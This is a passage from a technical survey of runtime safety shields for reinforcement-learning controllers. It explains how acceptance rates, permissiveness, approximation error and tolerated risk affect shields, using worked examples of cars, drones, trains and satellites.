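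A shield can also reject commands for different reasons. The supervisor in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) accepts or rejects the unverified controller's command at every time step. It rejects some commands because their estimated risk is too high. It rejects others without estimating their risk, because they would break the relation between the plant and the simplified model that the guarantee depends on. The proof does not cover these commands, though they may be harmless.

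In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield intervenes when the cost of the proposed command exceeds a threshold that can change from step to step. The shield may therefore accept a command and later reject the same command in the same physical state. The formula for IR still applies if x includes the current threshold.

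Some published rates have similar names but don't measure how often a shield changes commands. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, plots how often its shield uses a fallback version of itself in each training episode.

### A more permissive shield can accept less

One shield is at least as permissive as another if, in every state, it allows every command that the other allows. Corsi and colleagues define this order for controllers that return sets of commands, and also require the more permissive controller to cover every state that the other covers. Two shields cannot be ranked if each allows, in some state, a command that the other forbids. But if some controller can satisfy a safety specification, there is a single most permissive shield for it, which the game in the previous section produces.

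In a given state, a more permissive shield is more likely to accept the controller's proposal because its allowed set is larger, but it does not always have a higher acceptance rate over a whole run.

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork between a wide road and a narrow one, and its controller proposes the narrow road. A cautious shield forbids this and sends the robot down the wide road, where the controller drives well and the shield accepts its next ten commands. The shield's acceptance rate is 10 of 11, or 91 percent. A second shield allows everything the cautious one does, and also the narrow road. On that road, the controller steers too close to the edge in five of the next ten steps, and the shield corrects it each time. This shield's acceptance rate is 6 of 11, or 55 percent. Both shields keep the robot safe, but the more permissive one has the lower acceptance rate because the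 extra freedom brings the robot to places where the controller makes more mistakes.

*Towards Responsible AI* avoids this effect by comparing shields over all situations instead of one run. For each controller, it considers every history of observations and commands after which the shield would interfere, including histories that the shielded plant never produces. One shield is better than another if, for every controller, the other shield would interfere after all the same histories and possibly more. In the robot example, the cautious shield would make the same five corrections on the narrow road if the robot were there, and it also interferes at the fork. The permissive shield is therefore better under this definition.

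Such a comparison does not always identify a best shield. The thesis gives the example of the liveness property "command *a* occurs at least once". If the controller never chooses *a*, any correct shield must eventually force it. But if the controller would have chosen *a* one step later, the shield has interfered unnecessarily. A shield that waits longer is better for this controller, but no waiting time is long enough for all controllers. The comparison also gives every interference the same weight, whether it changes a speed slightly or stops the plant.

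In experiments by Stolz and colleagues, a higher intervention rate did not always mean worse performance. They simulated a vehicle that has to reach a goal among ten circular obstacles, and varied its mass, braking force and acceleration force. They tested five trained controllers in 100 episodes per setting. Weaker brakes lengthened the braking distance, and the shield intervened more often. Lower mass or a higher acceleration force also led to more interventions, but the reward and the share of episodes in which the vehicle reached its goal stayed similar or improved. Stolz and colleagues had proposed a high intervention rate as a sign that controller and shield are poorly matched. After these experiments, they found the median reward per episode more informative, and recommended combining it with task-specific measures.

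### Necessary and unnecessary interventions

A low intervention rate is good only if the shield still intervenes whenever necessary. Researchers therefore try to separate necessary interventions from unnecessary ones, but they use "necessary" in two senses.

Corsi and colleagues call an intervention necessary if, without it, some disturbance in the model could push the plant out of the states from which the shield can guarantee safety. This definition depends on what could happen, so anyone with the model can apply it without running the plant.

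*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) calls an intervention necessary if it prevents a violation, and unnecessary if no violation would have happened in that run without it.

The two definitions can disagree about the same intervention. Suppose the car with the shield that allows for ice is on a dry road, 7 metres from the wall at speed 2. The shield rejects a command to accelerate, because speed 3 requires 9 metres if the road may be icy. By the definition of Corsi and colleagues, the intervention is necessary, since ice could have made a crash unavoidable. On the dry road, accelerating would have left the car 4 metres from the wall at speed 3, and full braking would have stopped it with a metre to spare. Whether there "would have been" a violation therefore depends on what the car does after accelerating.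 The intervention was unnecessary if the car brakes fully from then on, but necessary if the learned controller continues without a shield, because it then crashes two steps later. A share of necessary interventions is only meaningful if the experimenter states which continuation they assumed.

The length of the simulated continuation also affects whether an intervention is counted as necessary. In step 4 of the table above, accepting the command would have brought the car exactly to the wall, which the specification permits, but the car would have crashed one step later. Checking only the next state would make this intervention look unnecessary, even though it was the last one that could have prevented the crash.

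### Low counts in early experiments

Interventions can be very rare even when the controller is clearly unsafe. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, built shields for neural networks that control continuous plants. They approximate the network with a small program, such as a linear function of a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. They then search for a polynomial that is positive in every unsafe state and at most zero in a region that the plant never leaves once inside, as long as the program controls it. At run time, the shield predicts the next state under the network's command. If the polynomial is at most zero in that state, the shield lets the command through; otherwise it substitutes the program's command. The region serves as the safe set, although it may be much smaller than the largest possible one.

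In one test, the pendulum had to stay within 30 degrees of upright, with a similar limit on its angular velocity. The network had trained under much looser limits. Without a shield, it violated the tighter limits in 41 of 1,000 simulated runs. With the shield, there were no violations, and the shield overrode the network 414 times in 5,000,000 steps, an intervention rate of 0.00828 percent and an acceptance rate of more than 99.99 percent. The intervention rate is much lower than the unshielded failure rate of 4.1 percent because each run has 5,000 steps and a single bad command can make it fail.

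Across 15 benchmarks, the number of interventions ranged from 0 to 93,703. Seven of the shields never intervened, and their networks never failed in the tests. The highest count came from an oscillator with 18 state variables, whose network failed in 371 of 1,000 runs without a shield. Even there, the shield accepted 98 percent of the commands. According to the researchers' analysis, 74 percent of these interventions prevented an unsafe decision.

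Interventions can also far outnumber failures. In a simulated platoon of eight cars, the network failed in 40 runs without a shield, while the shield intervened 1,080 times. After a correction, the network often output another unsafe command at the next step, so the shield had to keep intervening until the cars reached a situation the network could handle. Zhu and colleagues found that every state in which the shield intervened was unsafe, so they attribute the high count to the network. They could not have told from the intervention rate alone whether the network or an overcautious shield was responsible.

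Zhu and colleagues also varied the degree of the polynomial. Polynomials of higher degree can describe a larger safe region, and the resulting shields tended to intervene less. For the pendulum, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced the number of interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. A more permissive shield will often intervene less, as it did here, when the controller and the test conditions stay the same. Counts from different experiments are not comparable, however. The paper's main results also use degree 4 but list only 65 interventions for a pendulum.

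### Aegis: fewer interventions and a weaker proof

Shi and colleagues set out to reduce both the computing time and the interventions of these shields. Their method, Aegis, replaces the polynomial with a much simpler test. The shield computes the command K of a linear fallback policy and compares it with the network's command c:

if |c − K| > λ, execute K; otherwise execute c

For a pendulum with the 30-degree limits, the fallback is K = −1.913η + 0.989ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity, and the threshold λ is about 0.22.

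The researchers tested Aegis on eight simulated systems, including a quadcopter, a car on a road and a platoon of four cars, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each. Without a shield, an average of 79 runs per system violated the specification, but none did with Aegis or the older shields of Zhu and colleagues. Aegis intervened 313 times per system on average, compared with 473 times for the older shields. (A summary in the paper gives 384 for Aegis, but the eight individual counts average 313.) The share of interventions that prevented a violation was on average 10.2 percent higher with Aegis.

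Expressed as acceptance rates, these results are 99.994 and 99.991 percent, which look almost the same. The averages also hide large differences between systems. One version of the cart-pole problem, in which a cart balances a pole, accounts for 63 percent of the total reduction, with 1,133 interventions instead of 1,941. The platoon had 17 interventions instead of 18.

The comparison also depends on what each method proves. Aegis first estimates a linear model of the plant by changing the state and the command slightly and recording the effect. It then computes the set of initial states from which the linear fallback keeps this model within the limits forever. If the set leaves out any permitted initial state, Aegis adjusts the fallback and tries again. For the pendulum, the first version failed at an angle of 20 degrees with an angular velocity of 20 degrees per second, and a few adjustments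 fixed this. This process proves that the fallback is safe *if it controls the linear model from the start*.

The threshold λ has no such proof. Aegis selects it by Bayesian optimisation, a search method that tries promising values and learns from the results. For each value, it simulates the plant with the network and the shield, and evaluates

log(V + 1) − N / (I + 1)

where V is the number of violations, N the number of necessary interventions and I the number of all interventions. The search looks for the value of λ with the lowest score. The first term penalises violations, and the second rewards a high share of necessary interventions. But the formula treats safety as something to trade against precision. With many interventions, a threshold that causes one violation and has a necessary share of 90 percent scores about 0.69 − 0.90 = −0.21. A threshold without violations and with a share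 of 10 percent scores −0.10, so the search would prefer the unsafe one.

A fixed threshold is also a crude test of safety, because the difference between two commands does not measure how close the plant is to danger. Suppose the fallback brakes whenever the car is moving (K = −1), and λ is 1. The shield then accepts every command to hold speed, because holding speed differs from braking by only 1. When the car is 2 metres from the wall at speed 2, holding speed makes a crash unavoidable. The same shield rejects a command to accelerate when the car is 100 metres from the wall, where accelerating is harmless.

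The proof for the fallback also does not fully cover the moment when it takes over. By then, the network may have moved the plant out of the set of initial states. For example, the pendulum starts within 20 degrees but could be at 28 degrees when the shield first intervenes. The fallback is guaranteed to recover from that state only if the verified set includes it. The proof is further limited because it uses a linear model of nonlinear systems. Shi and colleagues measured very small prediction errors in their simulations but acknowledge that the approximation may not suit every plant.

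In one test, they kept the verified fallback but chose the threshold λ at random. An average of 117 in 1,000 runs violated the specification, compared with 79 without any shield. The number of interventions also rose, to 642. A poorly chosen threshold can thus make a system less safe, even when the fallback is verified, because the shield intervenes at the wrong times.

Aegis had no violations in 8,000 runs, which is good evidence that it works under the tested conditions. This evidence is weaker than the older shields' guarantee that, if the model is right, every accepted command leads to a state in a region the verified program can maintain. The drop from 473 to 313 interventions is therefore between shields with different guarantees, and part of it may come from accepting commands that nobody has proved safe.

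### How to report an acceptance rate

An acceptance rate is interpretable only together with the conditions that produced it:

- **The controller and the shield**, including safety margins, the disturbances in the model, and the rule for choosing a replacement.
- **Whether the shield was active** or only checked commands in the background.
- **The runs**: their starting states, their length, and what ended them.
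- **The denominator**: all time steps, or only those at which the learned controller made a proposal.
- **The method of averaging.** If one run has 5 interventions in 10 steps and another has none in 90, the intervention rate is 5 percent over all steps, but 25 percent if the experimenter averages the rates of the two runs.
- **Violations** with and without the shield, since a component that accepts everything has a perfect acceptance rate.

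Comparing the permissiveness of two shields also requires their allowed sets, or at least the results of several controllers from the same starting states. The size and duration of the corrections help show how disruptive they were.

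## Continuous and imperfectly known systems

A plant whose position and speed can take any value has infinitely many states, so the game algorithm may never finish. Sometimes a formula gives the safe set directly, as the braking distance does for a car on a straight road. But Corsi and colleagues note that controlling nonlinear plants to satisfy a temporal-logic specification is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

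Designers therefore approximate the safe set. The guarantee holds only if the approximation contains no unsafe states, which in practice means leaving out some safe ones too. The shield then rejects any command that could lead to an omitted state, even if an exact shield would accept it. The number of safe commands it rejects depends on how the designer constructs the approximation.

### Dividing the state space into cells

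Corsi and colleagues divide the state space into a grid and treat each cell as one state of a finite game. For every cell and command, they compute a set of cells that is certain to contain the next state, for any starting point in the cell and any disturbance. The environment picks the next cell from this set, and the algorithm for finite games computes which commands are safe for the whole of each cell. At run time, the shield finds the cell that contains the current state and permits the commands that are safe there.

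Suppose the car from the earlier examples can be at any distance from the wall, not just a whole number of metres, and the designer uses cells two metres long. The car is 7 metres away at speed 2, and the controller proposes accelerating to 3. This is safe, because the car would end up 4 metres from the wall and needs only 3 to stop. In the game, however, the car is somewhere between 6 and 8 metres away, and accelerating takes it to somewhere between 3 and 5. That range overlaps the cell from 2 to 4 metres, which also contains points such as 2.5 metres, where a car at speed 3 can no longer stop. The shield therefore rejects the command. Solving the whole game gives these minimum distances:

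| New speed | Exact minimum distance | With two-metre cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 2 m |
| 2 | 3 m | 4 m |
| 3 | 6 m | 8 m |

The loss builds up over several steps. A car that moves one metre may cross into the next cell, and its possible positions in the game then extend to the far end of that cell, as if it had moved two metres. Cells one metre long would give exact distances here only because this car always moves a whole number of metres. For most plants, no grid fits the motion exactly, so finer cells reduce the loss without eliminating it.

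Shields with finer cells also take longer to compute. Corsi and colleagues model a robot by its position and heading. With cells of 0.10 by 0.10 in position and 0.30 radians in heading, preparing the model and the shields took about 3 minutes on a personal computer. With cells of 0.06 by 0.06 and 0.20 radians, it took 19 minutes for roughly four times as many cells. Halving the cell width in every dimension multiplies the number of cells by 8 with three state variables and by 64 with six.

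### Barrier functions

A barrier function describes the safe set with a formula instead of a grid. It assigns a number h(x) to every state x, and the states where h is zero or more serve as the safe set. Stolz and colleagues use one such function for each circular obstacle in their vehicle simulation:

h(x) = distance to the obstacle − m·v² / (2F)

Here m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its greatest braking force, so the term after the minus sign is the braking distance. The shield accepts a command if the next state satisfies

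h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x)

for every obstacle, where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 1, the next state only has to be in the safe set. With γ = 0.5, h may fall by at most half in one step, so the shield begins to slow the vehicle while it is still far away. A smaller γ makes the approach gentler, but it also makes the shield reject commands that would have been safe.

If the learned controller's command u fails the test, the shield solves an optimisation problem:

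minimise ‖u − ũ‖ over all commands ũ that the plant can execute and that satisfy the condition for every obstacle

For example, a 1-kilogram vehicle with a braking force of 2 newtons is 10 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 4 metres per second. Its braking distance is 4 metres, so h is 6. The controller proposes accelerating with 2 newtons for half a second. In the model of Stolz and colleagues, this brings the vehicle to 5 metres per second at a distance of 7.5 metres, where the braking distance is 6.25 metres and h is 1.25. A shield with γ = 1 accepts the command. With γ = 0.5, h must be at least 3 after the step, and the force closest to the proposed one that achieves this is about 0.77 newtons.

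This method needs no grid, so it can handle plants with many state variables, but somebody has to find a suitable h. The region h describes may be much smaller than the true safe set. For example, the function above accounts only for braking, although a vehicle that can't stop in time may still be able to steer past a narrow obstacle. Steering also makes the condition nonlinear in the command. Stolz and colleagues replace the condition with a linear approximation, which makes the optimisation fast, and tighten it by a margin that covers the approximation error. The shield therefore rejects some safe commands that fall within this margin.

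### Checking at run time that a fallback could recover

A designer who has a verified fallback controller can leave most of the work until run time. The designer first computes a small *invariant region*, which the plant never leaves while the fallback controls it. For every proposed command, the shield then runs a simulation, which Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, sets out in these steps:

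1. Execute the proposed command for one step.
2. Let the fallback control the plant for the next N steps.
3. Accept the command if the plant stays within the safety limits throughout and ends in the invariant region. Otherwise, execute the fallback's command.

If the plant starts in the invariant region, the shield can always return it there. The shield accepts a command only after checking a recovery for it, and carries out that recovery if it rejects the next command. The learned controller can therefore use many states outside the invariant region.

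The number of steps N affects how much the shield permits. In the car example, suppose the fallback is full braking and the invariant region is all states in which the car stands still. Braking from speed 3 takes three steps, so with N = 2 the shield would never let the car reach speed 3, even a kilometre from the wall. Too short a simulation makes this shield reject too much because the recovery check has to find a safe ending, whereas a shield that only looks a few steps ahead for a crash accepts too much if its search is too short. A longer simulation corrects the problem but takes more time at every step. It cannot make up for a poor fallback, since the shield accepts only commands from which that controller can recover.

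### States with no permitted command

A shield that rejects a command needs another one to execute. The game on cells guarantees one, because the algorithm removes every cell without a permitted command. The recovery check also always has a command available. Shields that enforce a set of formulas have no such guarantee. For example, when a car has a wall ahead and a lorry close behind, one rule requires braking and the other forbids it. There may then be no command that satisfies both rules, even though each rule alone always permits one.

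Stolz and colleagues state that for every state in a barrier shield's safe set, there must be a command that keeps the plant in the set under all disturbances. Distance to an obstacle doesn't meet this condition as a barrier function, because a car can be a positive distance from a wall and still be moving too fast to stop. Even with a good barrier function, the margins added for approximation errors can leave no allowed command.

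*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to check the rules before deployment. The solver must prove that for every possible observation and every record of recent steps, at least one command satisfies all the rules. This is harder with continuous quantities than in a finite game, and for some specifications the solver might never finish. Kim and colleagues identify a class of rules for which it always finishes, in which the current state and command fully determine the next values that the rules refer to.

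Their main test shows that trial runs can miss a failure that the proof catches. A robot had to reach a target using laser distance measurements. Rules against collisions often left it moving back and forth in front of an obstacle, so the researchers added a rule that forbids repeating a command in the same place within a certain number of steps. They sorted the continuous commands into groups so that they could be compared. With 3 groups and a memory of 100 steps, the shield ran out of commands in 336 of 500 episodes. With 30 groups and the same memory, this never happened in 500 episodes, but the solver showed that it could. The robot can use up all 30 groups in one place within 100 steps, even if it rarely stays there long enough to do so.

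### Learning the model from data

All these constructions need a model of the plant. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) builds one from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, a command and the next state. The model is a *Gaussian process*, which gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, with inputs transformed by a neural network. If the unknown dynamics are smooth enough and the designer knows a bound on how irregular they can be, the prediction error stays below a computable limit with high probability.

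Reed and Lahijanian then divide the state space into cells. They compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a command takes the plant from one cell to another, because the exact probability depends on where in the cell the plant is and on the learned model's unknown error. The cells, commands and bounds form an *interval Markov decision process*, in which an imagined adversary may choose any probabilities within the bounds.

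Suppose a command can lead to three cells. The probability of a later violation is zero from cell A and 4 percent from B, while C already violates the specification. The probability of reaching each cell is known only within bounds, which are 70 to 98 percent for A, 1 to 15 percent for B, and 0 to 3 percent for C. In the worst case, the command leads to C with probability 3 percent, to B with 15 percent, and to A with the remaining 82 percent. The violation probability is then 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.036, or 3.6 percent. If the designer tolerates 5 percent, the shield allows the command. With less data, the upper bound for C might be 6 percent, which would raise the result to 6.6 percent. The shield would then forbid the command, even if the true probability of reaching C is only 1 percent.

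The violation probability of each cell depends on which commands remain, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it computes the highest violation probability that any controller could cause from each cell when using the remaining commands against the worst adversary. It then removes every command whose expected violation probability reaches the tolerated limit and recomputes the probabilities, because forbidding a command in one cell can make other cells safer. If all the commands in a cell exceed the limit, the algorithm keeps the least risky one but does not count the cell as safe. When no more commands are removed, every controller that starts in a safe cell and uses only the remaining commands stays below the limit. Reed and Lahijanian call the result maximally permissive, although the limitation that Heck and colleagues proved for tolerated risk applies here too.

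On a system with two quantities, the shields met their specifications in 1,000-step simulations from a million random starting states. Building the model took about 16 minutes, and computing a shield took less than a second.

A more demanding test simulated an Earth-observing satellite in Basilisk, a simulator approved for flight work. The satellite had 35 commands, one each for pointing at the sun, sending data to the ground, and slowing its reaction wheels, and one for photographing each of 32 targets. The model described the satellite by six quantities, including its power level and wheel speed. Power below 20 percent or excessive wheel speed counted as unsafe. The specification allowed at most a 5 percent chance of becoming unsafe within the next two one-minute steps.

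The method guaranteed the specification for 59.6 percent of the grid's 51,450 cells and could not verify any command for 20.4 percent. Reed and Lahijanian do not explain the remaining fifth, which may be cells that are unsafe from the start. They then simulated 1,000 satellites in random low orbits for ten orbits, with commands chosen at random. All 1,000 remained safe with the shield, whereas without it all of them failed well before the end, usually because they ran out of power.

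This result goes far beyond what the proof covers. Ten low orbits take roughly 15 hours, and a 5 percent limit on violations in each two-minute window guarantees very little over that time. When Reed and Lahijanian asked for safety at all times instead, the method found no safe command in any state. They suspect the choice of quantities in the model, which includes how fast the wheels spin but not in which direction, and so can't be used to predict whether a manoeuvre will slow them down or speed them up. The learned controller can't be the reason, because the method doesn't take it into account, and the task isn't obviously impossible, since 1,000 satellites survived ten orbits of random commands with a much weaker shield.

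### Recovery checks with a learned model

Goodall also uses Gaussian processes, but for the recovery check. The model predicts the next state as a normal distribution and passes this distribution through each step of the simulated recovery, producing a series of ellipsoids that should contain the plant's state with high probability. The shield accepts a command only if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies in the invariant region. With little data the ellipsoids are large and the shield rejects more commands, but they shrink as the plant collects data. The tolerated risks of the individual steps add up, so a risk of 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps gives a guaranteed safety probability of at least 90 percent.

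In ten simulated tasks, the shielded controllers had no violations at the end of training. They had some early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates had become accurate, when the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted distributions are nearly normal. In the four obstacle-avoidance tasks, these distributions failed a statistical test of this assumption from the twelfth predicted step onwards, so the evidence for safety in those tasks comes more from the simulations than from the proof.

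The checks are slow. For a cart balancing a pole, selecting a command took 0.75 seconds with a 5-step recovery and 6.5 seconds with a 100-step recovery. The alternative is to simulate many random recoveries, but showing with 99 percent confidence that the risk is below 0.0001 requires about 46,000 simulations with no failures. Running only 5,000 took 116 seconds with the 100-step recovery.

A simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables never fell, but the shield intervened at every step, so the acceptance rate was zero. The robot collected the full reward for staying upright and none for moving forward. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the simple linear fallback and the small invariant region available for such a complex system. Better training could not have raised the acceptance rate much, because the shield left the controller almost no actions to choose from.

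### Shields that adapt at run time

A fixed shield has to allow for everything its designer did not know. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe shields that become more permissive as the plant gathers measurements. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e. If it is at position x with speed v, it may accelerate only if

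x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)² / (2B) ≤ e

where A is the acceleration, B the braking rate and T the longest time until the next command. The left-hand side is the position at which the train would stop if it accelerated for the whole interval and then braked.

The train may not respond exactly as commanded. Feng and colleagues assume that a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max, the train is guaranteed a braking rate of at least θ_min·B − φ_max. Suppose B is 1 metre per second squared and the train travels at 20 metres per second. With θ_min = 0.7 and φ_max = 0.1, the shield has to allow 333 metres for braking. If measurements raise θ_min to 0.9 and lower φ_max to 0.02, the distance falls to 227 metres, and the shield accepts many commands it would have rejected before.

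An expert uses a proof assistant to prove once that the shield is safe for all values of the bounds. At run time, the shield only has to insert the current bounds into the formula. The proof requires that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, because otherwise new measurements alone could make the train's current state unsafe. The measurements are noisy, so the bounds hold only with a certain probability, and the designer has to decide how much risk of a wrong bound to accept.

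Some quantities, such as the slope of the track, vary from place to place. Feng and colleagues assume that the effect of the slope changes by at most k per metre. A bound measured at one point remains valid d metres away if the shield adds k·d to it, so the shield is most permissive near places where the train has taken measurements.

Corsi and colleagues deal with unsafe regions that become known only at run time. Their robot detects obstacles within a small square around it. A square of 400 cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles, too many to compute a shield for each, so they compute 400 shields in advance, each for a world in which one particular cell is blocked. At run time, a command is allowed only if the shields for all the blocked cells allow it. This can leave a state with no allowed command, for example if one shield permits only left turns and another only right turns.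 The game algorithm then runs again to remove such states. This second run is fast because most of the unsafe commands are already gone.

In tests on 70 random navigation problems, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new one from scratch. The advantage grew with finer cells. But each step of the robot's model lasts only 0.1 seconds, so a real robot might have to wait for its shield.

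Replacing one shield with another is also risky, because a new obstacle may have come into view and left the new shield with no permitted command for the current state. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything outside the visible square as blocked, so each shield keeps the robot in the area it has already seen. If the new shield permits nothing, the old one stays active until a usable one is available. They prove that this is safe as long as the obstacles do not move, but it is also very cautious, and the robot got stuck in some simulations.

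### When the plant changes and the shield does not

The train's shield assumes that θ and φ stay the same. If the brakes wear out, a bound based on old measurements is no longer true. A fixed shield has the same weakness, and Stolz and colleagues measured its effect in their vehicle simulation. They designed the barrier shield for a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5 without updating the shield.

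Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. This is because braking distance in the formula for h is inversely proportional to braking force, so a vehicle with a force of 0.5 needs four times the distance that the shield allows for. Stolz and colleagues eliminated the collisions in all settings by entering the correct values into the shield, without retraining the controller.

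An outdated shield can also be too strict. When the brakes were stronger than the shield was designed for, the vehicle could stop sooner, so updating the shield gave the controller more freedom and let it reach its goal more often. The simulation supplied the correct braking values in this experiment, but on a real vehicle somebody has to notice the wear and measure it. Designing the shield for the worst possible brakes avoids this problem but makes it overly cautious while the brakes are good.

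### How many rejections come from the approximation

Either the controller or the approximation may be responsible for a low acceptance rate. To tell which, an experimenter has to test every rejected command with a more exact shield in the same state.

In the earlier example, a car starts 10 metres from the wall and its controller always proposes acceleration. With two-metre cells, the shield accepts two commands and rejects the third, at 7 metres and speed 2. After seven steps the car stands one metre from the wall, and the shield has accepted 2 of 7 commands, compared with 3 of 7 for the exact shield. From then on, it rejects every proposal to move, because the car's cell also includes positions right at the wall. After 100 steps it has accepted 2 commands, and the exact shield would have accepted 3 in its own run. The two rates are almost equal, but 94 of the 98 commands rejected by the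 shield with two-metre cells were safe in the state where the controller proposed them.

Most real plants have no exact shield to compare against, but a shield with finer cells can serve instead. If the finer shield is sound and accepts a command that the coarser one rejected, the coarser shield's approximation caused the rejection. If both reject the command, it remains unknown whether approximation was the cause.

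When the designer also has to learn the model, it helps to know whether coarse cells or scarce data cause the rejections. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, keep the two apart. For each command, they compute a lower bound on the probability that the plant can remain safe:

lower bound = estimate − d·L·δ − β·σ

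The first margin, d·L·δ, covers the position within the cell. It is proportional to the cell size δ, while d and L describe the model's features and how quickly they change. The second margin, β·σ, covers the lack of data, and σ is large for states and commands that resemble few recorded ones. The shield permits the command if the lower bound is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated risk.

Suppose the estimate is 0.99, each margin is 0.05 and ε is 0.05. The lower bound is 0.89, so the shield rejects the command because it requires 0.95. Unlimited data or infinitely small cells would each remove only one margin, raising the bound to 0.94. To accept the command, the designer could reduce both margins to 0.02. This takes cells 2.5 times smaller in every direction and about six times as much data, since σ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. For a plant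 with six quantities, the number of cells would grow by a factor of 244. The margins also accumulate if the specification covers several steps.

Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a safe set chosen to fit a dataset may look safer on that dataset than it is. They therefore construct the set from one dataset and certify it with another that they collect independently. The data used for certification does not help enlarge the safe set.

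Halving the sides of the cells in Reed and Lahijanian's satellite example would increase their number from 51,450 to about 3.3 million. Building the original model took 17 hours, and building the finer one would take 45 days even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of cells. If Reed and Lahijanian are right that the method found no command that is safe for all time because the model omits the wheels' direction of rotation, a finer grid would not help.

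## Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive once risk is tolerated

Designers who learn a model from data tolerate a small probability of violation because they cannot rule out errors in the model. Tolerating risk can also make sense when the model is exact, because a shield that guarantees absolute safety rejects every command that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. For example, if a robot's brakes fail once in a million stops, such a shield never lets the robot drive towards anything it could hit.

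*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of sensors and actuators, which fail rarely but sometimes catastrophically. A model that ignores failures is too optimistic, while one that lets the environment make a sensor fail at any moment may leave no safe commands. The alternative is to assign each failure a probability and limit the probability of a violation. The limit usually applies to a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission, because even a tiny risk at every step makes a violation certain if the plant runs forever.

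### Threshold shields

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that compares the risks of the available commands. For each command u, a program calculates risk(u), the lowest violation probability that the plant can still achieve after u. If "best" is the smallest of these values in the current state, the shield allows u when

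δ · risk(u) ≤ best

The designer sets the shield's strictness by choosing δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0, the shield allows every command. With δ = 0.5, it allows commands up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 1, it allows only the safest. Every setting allows the safest command, so the controller always has at least one available. The shield stores the risks in a table, and the designer can change δ while the plant is running.

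Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They left the dots out of the shield's model because dots do not affect safety, cutting it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The shield looked ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the learner won 4 percent of its training games without the shield and 84 percent with it. In larger mazes, the shield raised the win rate from 4 to 40 percent with two ghosts and from 1 to 7 percent with three. With four ghosts, the learner never won, even with the shield, because ten steps were too few to keep several ghosts from encircling the player.

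Even with a longer horizon, the shield would still calculate risk(u) as if the controller will behave as safely as possible after u. Nothing forces the controller to do so, and the shield makes the same assumption again at the next step.

An example from Heck and colleagues, adapted here to a drone, shows the effect. The drone flies two legs and then lands. On each leg, it can take a shortcut with a 10 percent risk of crashing or a detour with no risk. Landing carries a 10 percent risk whichever routes it took, and the designer tolerates a 20 percent risk overall.

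| Route | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| Two detours | 10% |
| One short cut, one detour | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| Two short cuts | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |

Assuming the drone takes a detour on the second leg, the risk is 10 percent if it also takes a detour on the first leg and 19 percent if it takes a short cut there. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows the short cut, because half of 19 is less than 10. The figures are the same on the second leg, so the shield allows another short cut, and the total risk exceeds the limit. With 20 legs instead of two, every short cut would pass the same check, and a drone that took them all would crash with probability 89 percent. Raising δ above 0.53 prevents this, but the shield then forbids even a single short cut, a risk the designer would accept.

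Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation very likely. They also describe a stricter rule that allows a command only if the risk would stay below a limit even when the worst possible decisions follow. This rule can leave the plant with no permitted command. If the drone had to fly three legs, the rule would forbid even a detour on the first, because two short cuts could follow and bring the risk to 27.1 percent.

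*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defends shields that ignore past risks, on the grounds that counting them restricts the controller even when they did no harm. A drone that has survived a short cut is in no more danger than one that took the detour, but the specification limits the probability of a crash over the whole flight. Of 1,000 drones that take both short cuts, about 271 will crash, although the designer accepted only 200. An operator who has promised a crash limit for a fleet therefore needs a shield that counts past risks.

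Threshold shields are still used because they are easy to compute. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a memoryless shield for this reason. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows any command after which the plant can still meet the threshold "when ignoring past risk". The threshold in these designs applies to one decision at a time and does not limit the risk of a whole run.

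### The coin toss

A shield that keeps track of past risk can enforce a limit on the whole run, but it cannot also leave every acceptable controller alone. Heck and colleagues prove this with a plant that has only five states. A run begins with the toss of a fair coin, which leads to one of two states. In each, the controller chooses between a safe command and a fatal one, and then the run ends. The designer tolerates a violation probability of 0.5. Four controllers are possible if each always makes the same choice in the same state:

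| After heads | After tails | Violation probability | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| fatal | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
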